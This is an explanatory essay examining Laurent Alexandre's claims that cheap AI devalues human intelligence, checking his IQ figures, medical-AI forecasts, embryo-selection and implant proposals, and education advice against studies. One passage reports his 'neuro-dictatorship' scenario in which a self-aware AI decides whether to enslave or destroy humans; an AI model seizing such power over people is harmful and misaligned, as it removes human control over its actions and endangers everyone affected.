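# Laurent Alexandre on the "war of intelligences" between humans and AI

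## Who is Laurent Alexandre, and what does he mean by a "war of intelligences"?

Laurent Alexandre, born in 1960, is a French urological surgeon, internet entrepreneur and essayist. Since 2017 he has argued that cheap artificial intelligence is destroying the value of human intelligence. He uses "war of intelligences" to mean the competition between human brains and AI for economic value and, in his later writing, for control. According to the biographical note to his *Le recul de la mort*, he studied at Sciences Po, the business school HEC and ENA, the college that trained France's senior civil servants, and founded the health website Doctissimo with Claude Malhuret in the 1990s. He had sold the site and was running a genome-sequencing company by the time he spoke to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin for *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*.

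He came to AI by way of biology. His first essay predicted that biotechnology would push back death, though he told the same newspaper that he kept his distance from transhumanism, the view that technology should extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their natural limits. His training is in medicine and administration, not computer science. As a commentator he addresses very different audiences: in spring 2019 he wrote for *The Progressive Post*, a magazine of the European centre-left, and in June 2023 he spoke in Paris at a conference of the European nationalist right, which Jordan Bardella, president of the Rassemblement National, closed. His main books are these:

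- *La mort de la mort* (2011), "the death of death", on biotechnology and the lengthening of life.
- *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (2016), twelve questions about transhumanism, with the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier.
- *La guerre des intelligences* (2017), the book that set out his thesis.
- *L'IA va-t-elle aussi tuer la démocratie ?* (2019), with the politician Jean-François Copé. It sometimes carries the date 2023, but a book distributor lists it for 30 January 2019, and the author note to Alexandre's 2019 article in *The Progressive Post* already calls it his latest book.
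- *La guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* (2023), a new and much longer edition of the 2017 book.
- *ChatGPT va nous rendre immortels* (2024), on AI and the retreat of death.
- *Ne faites plus d'études* (2025), with the essayist Olivier Babeau, on education.
- *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* (2026), a co-written book on the coming French presidential election, which he presented in an interview with the technology journalist Jérôme Colombain, *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA* (2026).

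### The argument of 2017

The case in *La guerre des intelligences* comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence decides who prospers.
2. AI makes intelligence almost free, while a human mind remains slow and costly to train.
3. People whose minds do not complement AI will therefore lose their economic value.

Alexandre opens the book by calling intelligence humanity's most precious asset, and later calls it "the mother of all inequalities". In his review of the book, *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), Luc Picard, an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, cites one piece of evidence Alexandre gives for this claim, that people with a very high IQ have a life expectancy fourteen years longer than people with a low IQ. Psychologists scale IQ test scores so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Alexandre concedes that IQ is a mediocre measure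 but still bases much of the book on it.

A fourteen-year gap in life expectancy is large, but it doesn't show that intelligence is the cause. People with high scores also tend to have more schooling, more money and safer jobs, and any of these could lengthen a life. Alexandre could answer that they have more money because they are more intelligent. That may be true, but the first premise has to establish it, and he takes it for granted when he cites the life-expectancy figure.

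Alexandre supports the second premise by comparing training times. He says it takes thirty years to train an engineer or a radiologist and a few hours to train an AI. This somewhat exaggerates the AI's advantage, because the thirty years include a whole childhood and the few hours leave out the collection of the training examples, many of which radiologists had to label. But the comparison also understates the advantage, because every new radiologist needs another thirty years, while a trained model only has to be copied. The low cost of copying, more than the speed of the first training run, makes machine intelligence cheap.

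The conclusion then follows from ordinary economics. When the price of something collapses, its substitutes lose value and its complements gain value. Cheap flights, for example, hurt night trains and help hotels. Alexandre asks whether a given brain will be a substitute for AI or a complement to it. A brain that does what AI does, only more slowly, is a substitute and will lose value.

Who would lose most is less clear than Alexandre suggests. In Dawn's *The war against artificial intelligence* (2017), a report on the stir that the book caused in Paris, he compares the coming change with 1789. The French Revolution ended the privileges of birth, and this century's revolution will "be known for having abolished the privileges of intelligence". In this account, AI is a leveller, and the old intellectual elite must compete with people it used to look down on. But the book also forecasts that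 humanity will split in two. Picard describes one group with an extremely high IQ and another that becomes mentally deficient by comparison, for which the state would have to create a "minimum of cognitive inferiority", a kind of welfare payment. In that case, AI rewards the clever and ruins everyone else. Both outcomes could happen, in sequence or in different trades, but they call for opposite policies, and the three-step argument alone does not establish which to expect.

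Alexandre's proposed remedy starts with a measure of how well a person works alongside AI, which he calls the QCIA (*quotient de complémentarité avec l'intelligence artificielle*). He would like society to move from IQ to this measure. The idea is sensible, since in his theory a person's value depends on how well they complement AI, not on how they rank against other people. Yet he still uses IQ in his main forecast, where he fears that the minimum IQ a person needs to stay competitive with AI will rise considerably from the 2030s.

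That forecast is harsh. IQ scores follow a normal curve, so half the population would clear a minimum of 100, about 16% would clear 115, and just over 2% would clear 130. Better schools or nutrition could raise everyone's abilities, but psychologists would then reset the average to 100, so a threshold in IQ points is a claim about what share of people the economy can use. And if complementarity is different from IQ, as the QCIA implies, no IQ threshold follows. A nurse with an IQ of 100 who is good at catching a chatbot's mistakes might be more useful than a brilliant analyst who does not look for them.

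### What ChatGPT changed

In 2017 all this was a forecast about systems that mostly recognised images and played games. By the 2023 edition, Alexandre could point to ChatGPT. He presents its spread to 200 million users within weeks as a turning point in history. He also warns that Sam Altman, the head of its maker OpenAI, wants to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, to compete with our brains. He says ChatGPT arrived at the worst moment, when leaders had not grasped its significance.

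Alexandre also sharpened his price argument in the new edition. In his Agence Europe review, *La guerre des intelligences*, the journalist Olivier Jehin quotes the central passage, where Alexandre writes that AI is becoming virtually free, while biological intelligence is rare, limited, slow to produce and very expensive, and goes on strike. Alexandre calls the result a "cognitive crisis". He thinks schools and brains have to change in response, and he leans towards genetic selection and implants to change brains.

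Alexandre's newer emphasis is on ownership. He holds that AI is stupid by nature and becomes intelligent only by processing enormous quantities of data, which ordinary users give away each time they search or post a picture. So intelligence may be nearly free to use, but a few firms own the costly means of producing it. He argues that tools like ChatGPT will structure human thought far more than search engines did, giving whoever controls them correspondingly more power, and he even imagines an equivalent of Orwell's Ministry of Truth. This makes the war of intelligences about power as well as wages. Concentrated ownership also complicates his original argument, because a monopolist need not keep the price of intelligence close to zero.

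Jehin recommends the book for its questions but criticizes its method, which he finds too often rests on "insufficient or inadequate data". His examples come from outside AI: climate change, and the counts of victims of witch hunts and Aztec sacrifices that Alexandre uses to argue that the world has never been so safe. But Alexandre also has the habit Jehin describes, of drawing more from a striking number than it supports, when he writes about AI.

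### An IQ for machines

The clearest case is a June 2023 speech, printed in the Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe*. Alexandre told the audience that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best large language model (an AI system trained on text to produce language), had a verbal IQ of 155. He added that ChatGPT was gaining three points a month and that only 20,000 French people still surpassed GPT-4.

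He named no source for the figure of 155. It very probably comes from the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen's article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test*, published in *Scientific American* in March 2023. Roivainen gave ChatGPT verbal subtests of the Wechsler scale, a standard adult intelligence test, and estimated its verbal IQ at 155, higher than 99.9% of the 2,450 Americans whose results set the norms. ChatGPT could not take the non-verbal half, which requires eyes and hands. Roivainen also reported that it could not work out that the father of Sebastian's children is called Sebastian. The figure is real, but it covers only the verbal half of the test, much of it vocabulary and general knowledge, on which a system trained on a large part of the internet was almost bound to do well.

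The figure of 20,000 is inconsistent with Alexandre's other numbers. A score of 155 is 55 points, or 3.67 standard deviations, above the mean, and on a normal curve about 0.012% of people score higher. In a population of 68 million, that is roughly 8,000 people. Alexandre's own percentage, 99.989% of the French below GPT-4, gives about 7,500. Twenty thousand people would correspond to an IQ of about 152. The error doesn't affect his argument and in fact understates his case, but it suggests that nobody checked the figure. No such count can be precise anyway, because a sample of 2,450 people contains, on average, less than one person who scores that high.

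Alexandre's claim that ChatGPT gains three IQ points a month is a worse problem. At that rate, its IQ would reach 278 after forty-one months, in November 2026. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and the rarest possible rank today, one person in eight billion, corresponds to about 195. ChatGPT would have passed that in the summer of 2024, and further points would not have put it ahead of anyone else, so 278 has no meaning as an IQ. The same problem applies to a forecast that Alexandre attributes in the speech to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that language models will have a million times GPT-4's intelligence by 2032. In the book, as Agence Europe quotes it, the forecast is that AI will be a million times more *powerful*. Power can mean computing operations, which can be counted, but there is no unit for measuring whether one model has a million times the intelligence of another.

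Better measures now exist. The evaluation group METR measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that this horizon was about an hour in March 2025, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The time horizon can keep rising after AI outperforms every human. It is also closer to what Alexandre cares about, since employers pay for finished tasks. However, the tasks are largely software, and a model that can do a day of programming may still be poor at some twenty-minute job in a hospital or a school.

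METR's figures support the most important point in Alexandre's speech, the speed of AI progress. He told a political audience in 2023 that machines were improving at a pace for which institutions had no plan, and they have continued to do so. But his picture of a single ladder, with humans and machines on different rungs, fails. He has doubts about it himself. Picard notes that amid his most dramatic predictions, Alexandre asks how far a human being can be reduced to a program, whether of DNA or of a computer. If the answer is "not entirely", then a machine can outrank nearly everyone on a vocabulary test and still lack things that people use every day without noticing, and the value of a human mind will depend on what those things are.

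### Doctors, orthodontists and empathy

Alexandre knows medicine firsthand, and he made forecasts about it that were precise enough to check. In 2017 he wrote that orthodontists would disappear by 2030. A dental assistant would scan the patient's mouth, and software in California would design about fifteen transparent aligners within minutes. The dentist would keep only the relationship with the client and would have to cultivate empathy. Doctors would be reduced to the role nurses have today, while medical and ethical power would pass to the designers of expert systems, all in the United States or China. Picard, whose own specialty was an obvious candidate for automation, thought these forecasts were probably exaggerated but worth taking seriously.

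Three years before the forecast's deadline, orthodontists are still working. The technology arrived much as Alexandre described it, and an American company, SmileDirectClub, tried to sell aligners to patients who never saw an orthodontist in person. It went bankrupt in 2023. Its failure shows that designing the aligner was only part of the job, but it doesn't refute the forecast, since debt can bankrupt a company with a good idea.

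Trials now offer evidence about AI and doctors, and it is mixed. The strongest results for AI come from screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women, radiologists read mammograms either in the usual way, with two readers for each scan, or with an AI that sorted the scans by risk so that most needed only one reader. Radiologists still made the decisions in the AI group. Results published in 2025 showed 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work in that group. The final report, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that no more cancers surfaced between screenings than under the usual method, and if anything slightly fewer.

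*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi, some with clinicians who had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes and some with clinicians who did not. Those with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. If such tools let staff with less training do work that once required a doctor, something like the demotion of physicians that Alexandre describes could follow. But here too the tool complemented clinicians by helping them do their own work better.

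In the 2023 speech, Alexandre doubted that humans would keep even the role of providing empathy, which he had left to the dentist six years earlier. He cited a study in "the great American journal JAMA" that he said had found a chatbot better than doctors and twice as empathetic. The study, by Ayers and colleagues (2023), appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, a sister journal. They took 195 questions from a public medical forum on Reddit, each with an answer from a verified physician. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, and a panel of health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them. The panel preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated 45.1% of them empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

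The gap in that last pair of figures is nearer tenfold than twofold, so Alexandre did not inflate the result, but he left out the setting. The physicians were volunteers replying to strangers on Reddit. Their replies averaged 52 words, while the chatbot's averaged 211. No patient judged the answers, the judges had co-written the study, and nobody separately assessed whether the advice was accurate. The physicians' short replies are weak evidence of how they would treat patients in person.

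Later work has nonetheless supported him on written empathy. Howcroft and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed fifteen studies and found that in thirteen, AI replies were rated significantly more empathetic than those of health professionals, nearly always in text. But in nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people who received an AI-written reply rated it as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had sent it. It seems they partly wanted someone to have taken the trouble. If so, some human empathy will keep its market value however well machines write, because buyers care who provides it, a factor the "war of intelligences" leaves out.

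By November 2026, in Colombain's interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, Alexandre was making the more careful claim that AI already treats patients better than doctors do "in certain fields". He also said that AI's great weakness, its tendency to invent facts, is disappearing. That depends on the model. On a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the questions it could not answer correctly (October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% (November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

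*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding that least fits a simple contest between humans and machines. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some had a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient forgets to mention. The study is about as close as anyone has come to measuring what Alexandre's QCIA is meant to capture, and it supports his view that working well with an AI is a separate skill, which most participants lacked.

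The philosopher Olivier Rey, who debated Alexandre at the Patriots for Europe Foundation conference, accepted that a country which neglects AI will end up dominated by those that do not. But he objected that using AI weakens the faculties it is supposed to complement. He quoted the poet Louis Aragon, who wrote that progress, by relieving him of a function, gradually makes him lose the organ. A possible example has since emerged in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced an AI that spots growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may explain the drop.

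Alexandre replied to Rey that he had been misunderstood and that he wanted children to have a broad general culture as well as mastery of the tools, because narrow technical knowledge loses its value within about five years. This answers the charge that he would produce narrow-minded technicians, but it does less to address the endoscopists' problem, which was a lack of practice rather than of general culture. These specialists had stopped practising the part of the job that the machine did for them, and they would need that skill when the machine made a mistake.

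## Does he think humans must be enhanced to keep up with AI?

Alexandre broadly thinks so, although he more often says that enhancement is coming than that he wants it. If AI keeps improving, and if unequal intelligence causes most other inequalities, a society can either support the people whom AI has outclassed or make them more intelligent. Alexandre rejects the first option. In a 2023 essay for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he calls universal basic income a nightmare that would park workers from the day they leave school until they enter a nursing home. He also thinks schools are very bad at reducing differences in intelligence, so he looks to enhancing the brain directly.

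Alexandre sees two complementary ways to raise intelligence directly. One is to select or edit embryos, and the other is to put electronics in the brain, as Elon Musk's company Neuralink is trying to do. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), reads their DNA and transfers the one with the best genetic score for some trait.

Alexandre expects competition to lead parents and governments to accept these techniques. Parents would see them as the only hope of giving their children a future, and governments would accept them because rival governments had. In the 2016 dialogue between Alexandre and Besnier, Alexandre cites polling in which 13% of the French, but 39% of the Chinese, approved of raising children's IQ by intervening on the foetus. He concludes that countries that practised eugenics would quickly become the masters. As in an arms race,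 a country might prefer that nobody enhanced their children and still not dare to be the only one to abstain.

### Equality through the brain

Alexandre predicts a eugenic arms race, but according to Jehin, he also thinks that enhancement could lead to an "ultra-egalitarian society". This follows from his premise that intelligence is the source of the other inequalities. Equal intelligence would remove that cause, leaving less for taxes and benefits to correct. In the 2023 essay, he predicts that the welfare state of 2050 will rest on neurotechnology, and that a high IQ for all will seem as obvious a right as equality between men and women. He compares this to the history of hygiene. The bourgeoisie imposed vaccination because the germs of the poor threatened them too, and he expects the elites of 2050 to spread intelligence because they will fear that less gifted people might destroy the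 social order.

Raising everyone's intelligence does not equalise it, which weakens the argument. If every couple picked the best of ten embryos, children in all families would gain roughly the same number of IQ points, and the gaps between families would stay the same. To close them, the state would have to give some families more enhancement than others, which would again be redistribution, but of IQ points instead of money.

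Cost is the other difficulty. In an interview with Revue Politique et Parlementaire, *L'Europe face à l'intelligence artificielle*, Alexandre says access will not be a problem because implants will become cheap, as mobile phones did. The prices of chips and DNA sequencing have collapsed, but those of neurosurgery and egg retrieval have not. In *Embryo selection*, the independent writer Gwern estimated that selecting for intelligence would add only about $2,000 for couples already paying for IVF, which itself costs several times as much in the United States. Alexandre seems to accept that the start would be unequal. In a section heading of the 2023 book, published in Brazil as *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (2024), he writes that the march towards equal intelligence will begin with an explosion of inequality. But the families who gained first would have good reason to keep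 going, so equality might never follow.

### Three futures and a new political divide

Near the end of the book, Alexandre sets out three futures, none of which is the equal society. The first is a "great conservative leap backwards", in which AI destroys jobs and voters elect a party that promises to put everything back as it was and resists implants and embryo selection. Alexandre calls people who refuse enhancement the "Amish of intelligence" and expects them to remain a minority.

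In the second future, countries and groups race to enhance their members. The world is still divided by religion and ethnicity, and each side comes to see enhancement as a way to dominate the others. The third is "neuro-dictatorship". Technology that can improve a brain can also control it, and a tech giant, an autocrat or a single party might use it to manipulate memories and convictions. In the extreme case, the dictator is a self-aware AI that decides whether to enslave humans or destroy them. Jehin points out that the three can overlap, and the second could easily lead to the third, since a government in a race for intelligence would have a strong motive to make enhancement compulsory.

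Alexandre also expects politics to reorganise for this reason. Left and right have long argued about how to share wealth, but if wealth follows intelligence and technology can change intelligence, the larger question becomes whether to change it. Picard reports his forecast that the most relevant political division will become the one between transhumanists and bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature.

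His French opponents lend this some support. They include Jacques Testart, a biologist who helped produce France's first IVF baby and who objects on ecological grounds, and Jean-Marie Le Méné, president of the Fondation Lejeune, a Catholic-inspired foundation that opposes abortion. The two would agree on little else. But a new disagreement can divide the existing parties internally without replacing them. In the June 2023 proceedings of the Patriots for Europe Foundation, a passage setting out the Rassemblement National's position says that the party seeks a balance between the two camps and often leaves its elected members free to decide. French parties handled abortion and same-sex marriage in much the same way, and the divide between left and right survived both issues.

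### How far does he endorse enhancement?

According to Jehin, Alexandre prefers genetic selection, "at least for the moment". The proceedings of the 2023 colloquium seem to contradict this reading. In a list of possible responses to AI, they describe neuro-enhancement as "not a viable solution" for the future of humanity. Yet in the same speech, Alexandre says the arrival of superintelligence would justify using Neuralink's implants.

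The line about viability is weak evidence of a change of mind. The foundation edited the speech for print and mixed in passages about what a "patriot party" should think, so the words may not be his. More important, he takes the opposite view in a later essay in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire. The essay mentions events of late July 2023, which places it after the colloquium. In it, he accuses "neuroconservatives" of leading France towards revolution and asks whether intellectual elites have the moral right to forbid families of modest means to raise their babies' IQ.

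His statements from other years also mix forecast, regret and advocacy. *Interview Laurent Alexandre*, a summary of a 2014 interview by Gènéthique, a bioethics site hostile to embryo selection, reports that he said "we have entered the eugenics century" and listed four stages, from the disappearance of embryos with mental disabilities to the modification of embryos by gene therapy. In the 2016 dialogue, he calls the return of eugenics a political bomb that nobody noticed, and says this saddens him. He points out that 97% of French pregnancies with a diagnosis of Down's syndrome end in termination, and refuses to treat that collective decision as banal. In an article that Worldcrunch published in English after the 2017 book, he writes that people will have "no choice" but to increase their brain capacity radically, and demands "universal brain development" instead of a universal income.

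He has been similarly ambivalent about long life. In the Le Quotidien du Médecin interview where he distanced himself from transhumanism, he predicted that living to 200 would soon be commonplace and that some people might reach a thousand. He returned to that promise in the title of his 2024 book, *ChatGPT va nous rendre immortels*.

These texts show that Alexandre thinks enhancement is unavoidable and would rather have the state distribute it than leave it to the rich. He also sets limits in headings late in the 2023 book, which call for preserving "our body of flesh", keeping any connection to the machine optional, and preferring chance to the risks of choosing. That last preference is hard to reconcile with picking embryos by their scores. His position has varied more between audiences than over time.

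### Does everything happen before birth?

Alexandre's case for altering brains depends on the claim that teaching does little to improve them. He writes that "tout se passe avant la naissance" (everything happens before birth) and, citing the behavioural geneticist Robert Plomin, that DNA determines more than half of our intelligence.

The number is reasonable, but Alexandre misreads it. Plomin's figures are estimates of heritability, which is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population at one time, that genetic differences account for. Twin studies of adults put it at half or more for IQ, but that does not mean that half of anyone's intelligence comes from DNA, or that the environment can make little difference. If every child in a country attended an identical school, schooling would explain none of the differences in their IQs, yet closing the schools would make every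 child do worse on the test.

Even a high heritability leaves a lot of room for other factors to affect IQ. If genes account for 50% of the variance, everything else accounts for the other 50%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.6 IQ points (15 multiplied by the square root of 0.5). A child whose circumstances improved from average to one standard deviation above average would gain about ten points. No policy could deliver all of that gain, because "everything else" includes luck and measurement error.

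Average IQ scores have also changed much faster than genes can. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* covers 960 samples of people who took a German vocabulary test between 1971 and 2007, and finds an average gain of 2.3 IQ points a decade. Alexandre's own book contains evidence that intelligence isn't entirely determined before birth. Picard notes that the book reports that average French IQ fell by four points between 1990 and 2009, and that latrines raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because they reduce childhood infections.

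The best evidence on schooling is the meta-analysis by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* They combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, and found that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points. The result depends on the research design, as *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) sets out:

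- Children born just before the cut-off date for school entry, who start a year earlier than children almost the same age, gain 5.2 points.
- Pupils whom a reform keeps in basic education for another year gain 2.1 points.
- Students who take another year of higher education gain 1.2 points over people with similar earlier scores.

The 2024 paper argues that measurement error inflates the last figure, and that the true effect of higher education may be smaller or even zero. The first two figures come from natural experiments and are harder to dismiss. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), which Ritchie also co-wrote, concluded that education improves particular skills more than general intelligence. That matters to someone who wants to raise intelligence itself, though perhaps not to employers.

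Alexandre could retreat to the narrower claim that school raises everyone without narrowing the gaps. Some evidence supports it. When France halved first-year primary class sizes in its poorest areas, a very expensive reform, pupils gained only 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics, which would equal one to two points on an IQ scale.

A reform in Norway did better. Between 1955 and 1972, the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, district by district. Researchers compared the military entrance test scores of more than 100,000 men and estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school. The extra years went to the pupils who would otherwise have left earliest. So schools can narrow gaps, at least when some children have been getting much less schooling than others. A country like France, where nearly everyone already stays in school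 until sixteen, has less to gain this way.

### What embryo selection and implants can deliver

Alexandre may underrate schools, and he also overrates embryo selection. The likely gain from selection is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo exceeds the average, multiplied by the standard deviation of predicted IQ among embryos from the same couple. The best of ten embryos is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average. But embryos from one couple are siblings, so they have only about half the genetic variance found among unrelated people, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

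Gwern took a third of the variance in IQ as an upper bound on what genetic scores based on common variants could explain. With a score that good, predicted IQ would vary among sibling embryos with a standard deviation of about six points (15 multiplied by the square root of one sixth). Choosing the best of ten embryos would add about nine points and the best of a hundred only about fifteen, and few couples produce even ten usable embryos.

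Real scores are weaker. Gwern calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated about 2.5. The highest recent figure comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. According to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, its online calculator gives about 7 points for the best of ten, assuming the chosen embryo implants. Siblings typically differ by around twelve points, so many parents who paid for the best-scoring embryo would still get a child who tests below the one they might otherwise have had.

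In the 2016 dialogue, Alexandre cites a much larger number. He says the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that embryo selection could raise a country's IQ by 60 points within a few decades. The source is probably a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They estimate that choosing one embryo in ten would add 11.5 points with a very good predictor, and that repeating this for five generations would add up to 65. Five human generations take more than a century. To fit them into a few decades, laboratories would have to grow eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells and breed several generations in a dish, which nobody has done with humans.

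Embryo selection is also too slow to help humans keep up with AI, the goal that is supposed to justify it. Alexandre credited ChatGPT with gaining three IQ points a month. At that rate, AI would match the gain from embryo selection in one to three months, while the selected child would need twenty years to grow up.

An implant would at least avoid that delay. But in 2026 brain implants are still experimental devices for people who have lost a function. *L'humain augmenté* (2024), from Inserm, France's national institute for health research, describes how they have helped paralysed people to control walking by thought, operate devices or speak through a computer. It treats Musk's talk of augmentation as fantasy. In one of the best results (Card et al., 2024), an implant let a man with motor neurone disease communicate at about 32 words a minute with 97% accuracy. Ordinary conversation runs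 at about 150 words a minute, so the implant, though a great help to him, would be of no use to someone who can speak.

Such a device reads signals from the brain and sends them to a computer that decodes them. Faster versions might one day link a healthy person to an AI more closely than a keyboard does. Even then, the AI would do the extra thinking, and the person would still need to know what to ask and when to distrust the answer.

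### Do Americans want it?

Alexandre often supports his forecast with a survey in the journal *Science*. At the 2023 colloquium he said that America had "massively" swung towards eugenics since the release of ChatGPT. As evidence, he said that 38% of Americans wanted to choose their baby by its genetic characteristics to get it into a good university, and 28% wanted to modify its DNA for the same purpose.

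The percentages are real, but the survey cannot show any effect of ChatGPT. Meyer, Tan and colleagues surveyed 6,823 people in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, for *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023). *Science* published the results in February 2023, which probably explains the mistake. A single survey could not have shown a change in opinion anyway.

The question was also narrower than Alexandre suggests. Respondents had to imagine that they were already using IVF and that embryo selection was safe, free and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. The 38% are those who put their likelihood of using it above 50%. The figure was 68% for a college entrance test preparation course with the same assumed benefit.

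Still, Meyer and colleagues agree with him that the demand is serious. They found that people under 35 and graduates were more willing to use embryo selection, and they warn that it could widen existing inequalities, which counts against an ultra-egalitarian outcome. They also tested something like his arms race by telling people that either one in ten or nine in ten prospective parents used embryo selection. The higher figure raised people's average stated likelihood of using it by five percentage points. This shows that other parents' choices do influence people, but the effect is much too small to suggest that parents would feel they had no choice.

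A later survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release and reported in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024), found that 72% of Americans approved of such screening in general, but approval was much lower for selecting traits than for avoiding disease. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) put the number of couples who had used the main American provider at only the low hundreds. Professional societies have warned that the technique is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026).

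### The objections of his French critics

Testart objects that transhumanism is another word for eugenics. Alexandre does not deny the connection. In Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), he distinguishes "negative" eugenics, which rejects an embryo because of what its DNA shows, from "positive" eugenics, which picks the best of several embryos or alters one. Testart replies that embryo selection does both at once, and that it is far more eugenic than abortion because there are many embryos outside the body. He seems to be right, since a clinic that ranks ten embryos and transfers the first has also rejected nine, and it can use the same ranking to avoid a disease or to seek a higher IQ.

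Besnier objects instead to Alexandre's reverence for IQ, which he calls a fetish from another age. He accepts that humans are perfectible and has no wish to live like the Amish. But for him, improving humanity also means improving the language and deliberation by which people decide what their tools are for, and a higher test score doesn't guarantee either. Alexandre answers that the distinction between repair and enhancement will break down. He says a vaccinated person is already augmented, and that nobody in 2080 will jail a blind man for wanting an artificial retina that sees better than a natural one. This is a good reply to someone who would ban all enhancement, but it doesn't address Besnier's point about what counts as an improvement, because everyone already agrees that better sight is one.

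When critics press him, Alexandre tends to reply that these changes are inevitable. He tells Besnier that the American technology giants are shaping tomorrow's humanity whether he likes it or not, and tells Testart that science cannot be stopped. Le Méné rejects this premise and calls such predictions paper tigers in his 2017 debate with Alexandre in Le Figaro Magazine, which is summarized in Gènéthique's *Transhumanism*.

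Embryo selection is legal and on sale in the United States. But about 70 countries prohibit editing embryos that will become children, and by early 2023 the only known children born from edited embryos were three Chinese children whose DNA a scientist had altered illicitly. In the 2017 debate, Alexandre himself asked for international regulation to stop what he called "transhumanist nomadism", in which people travel to wherever the rules are loosest. That request makes sense only if governments can still influence what happens.

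## What does he want schools and universities to do?

Alexandre wants schools to demand more of children and universities to keep most students for a much shorter time. Since 2017 he has held that formal education prepares people for an economy that AI is abolishing, but his remedy has changed. At first he wanted to rebuild schools, and later to add AI to a fairly classical education. By 2025 he was telling young people to stop studying, at least on the cover of a book.

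Education was central to his argument from the start. A library catalogue files *La Guerre des Intelligences* under teaching rather than computing, and summarises it as a book about the need for a revolution in education. In it he calls school an obsolete technology and asks for teaching informed by brain science and adapted to each child. If school is a technology, we should judge it by its results and drop it when something better comes along, as doctors do with treatments. That makes sense for a teaching method, but a school also looks after children while their parents work and makes them get on with people they didn't choose. A better way to teach fractions wouldn't do either of those things.

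### An hour a day with GPT-4

He was more practical in June 2023, when, according to the Patriots for Europe Foundation's proceedings, he said that children in every family should spend at least an hour a day on GPT-4 to master such tools instead of becoming their slaves. He called the failure to train children for this world a "political crime". He also thought that using GPT-4 well was as hard as the mathematics needed to enter the École polytechnique, France's most prestigious engineering school.

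The other half of his programme was the old-fashioned aim of having children read a great deal and become generalists. He quoted de Gaulle's remark that general culture is the school of command.

He gave no source for the five-year lifespan of technical knowledge on which he based this advice, and the figure can't be right for all technical knowledge, since anatomy and calculus stay useful much longer. But the claim is partly right. The economists David Deming and Kadeem Noray found in 2020 that American graduates in applied subjects such as engineering and computer science start with a large pay advantage, and that more than half of it disappears within about ten years as the skills employers want change. On those numbers, a technical education loses value quickly but doesn't become worthless, and Alexandre's 2023 conclusion that breadth is a good hedge is reasonable.

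He was less careful about how soon machines would replace teachers. He told the audience that by 2025, according to Bill Gates, parents would no longer rely on a schoolteacher to teach their children to read. They still do, and Gates had made a milder forecast in April 2023, that chatbots would be helping with reading and writing within eighteen months.

### The quarrel with Olivier Rey

Olivier Rey, the philosopher who shared the platform, said he thought exactly the opposite about education. He held that people must first grow up at a distance from AI to use it well.

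Rey's main reason was attention. Following Simone Weil, he said that what a pupil studies matters less than the ability to concentrate that the work builds. He recalled that the philosopher Michel Serres was delighted that Google could find a line of Virgil in seconds, when the search used to take Serres half a day. Rey answered that Serres had a taste for Virgil in the first place because he grew up without Google.

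He was also worried about judgement. ChatGPT answered correctly when asked for Fermat's last theorem. But when asked for Fermat's "middle theorem", which doesn't exist, it replied that there is always a prime number between two consecutive whole numbers. This is impossible, since there are no whole numbers between them. Rey expected GPT-5 to correct this mistake and make new ones, which only people with solid knowledge of their own would notice.

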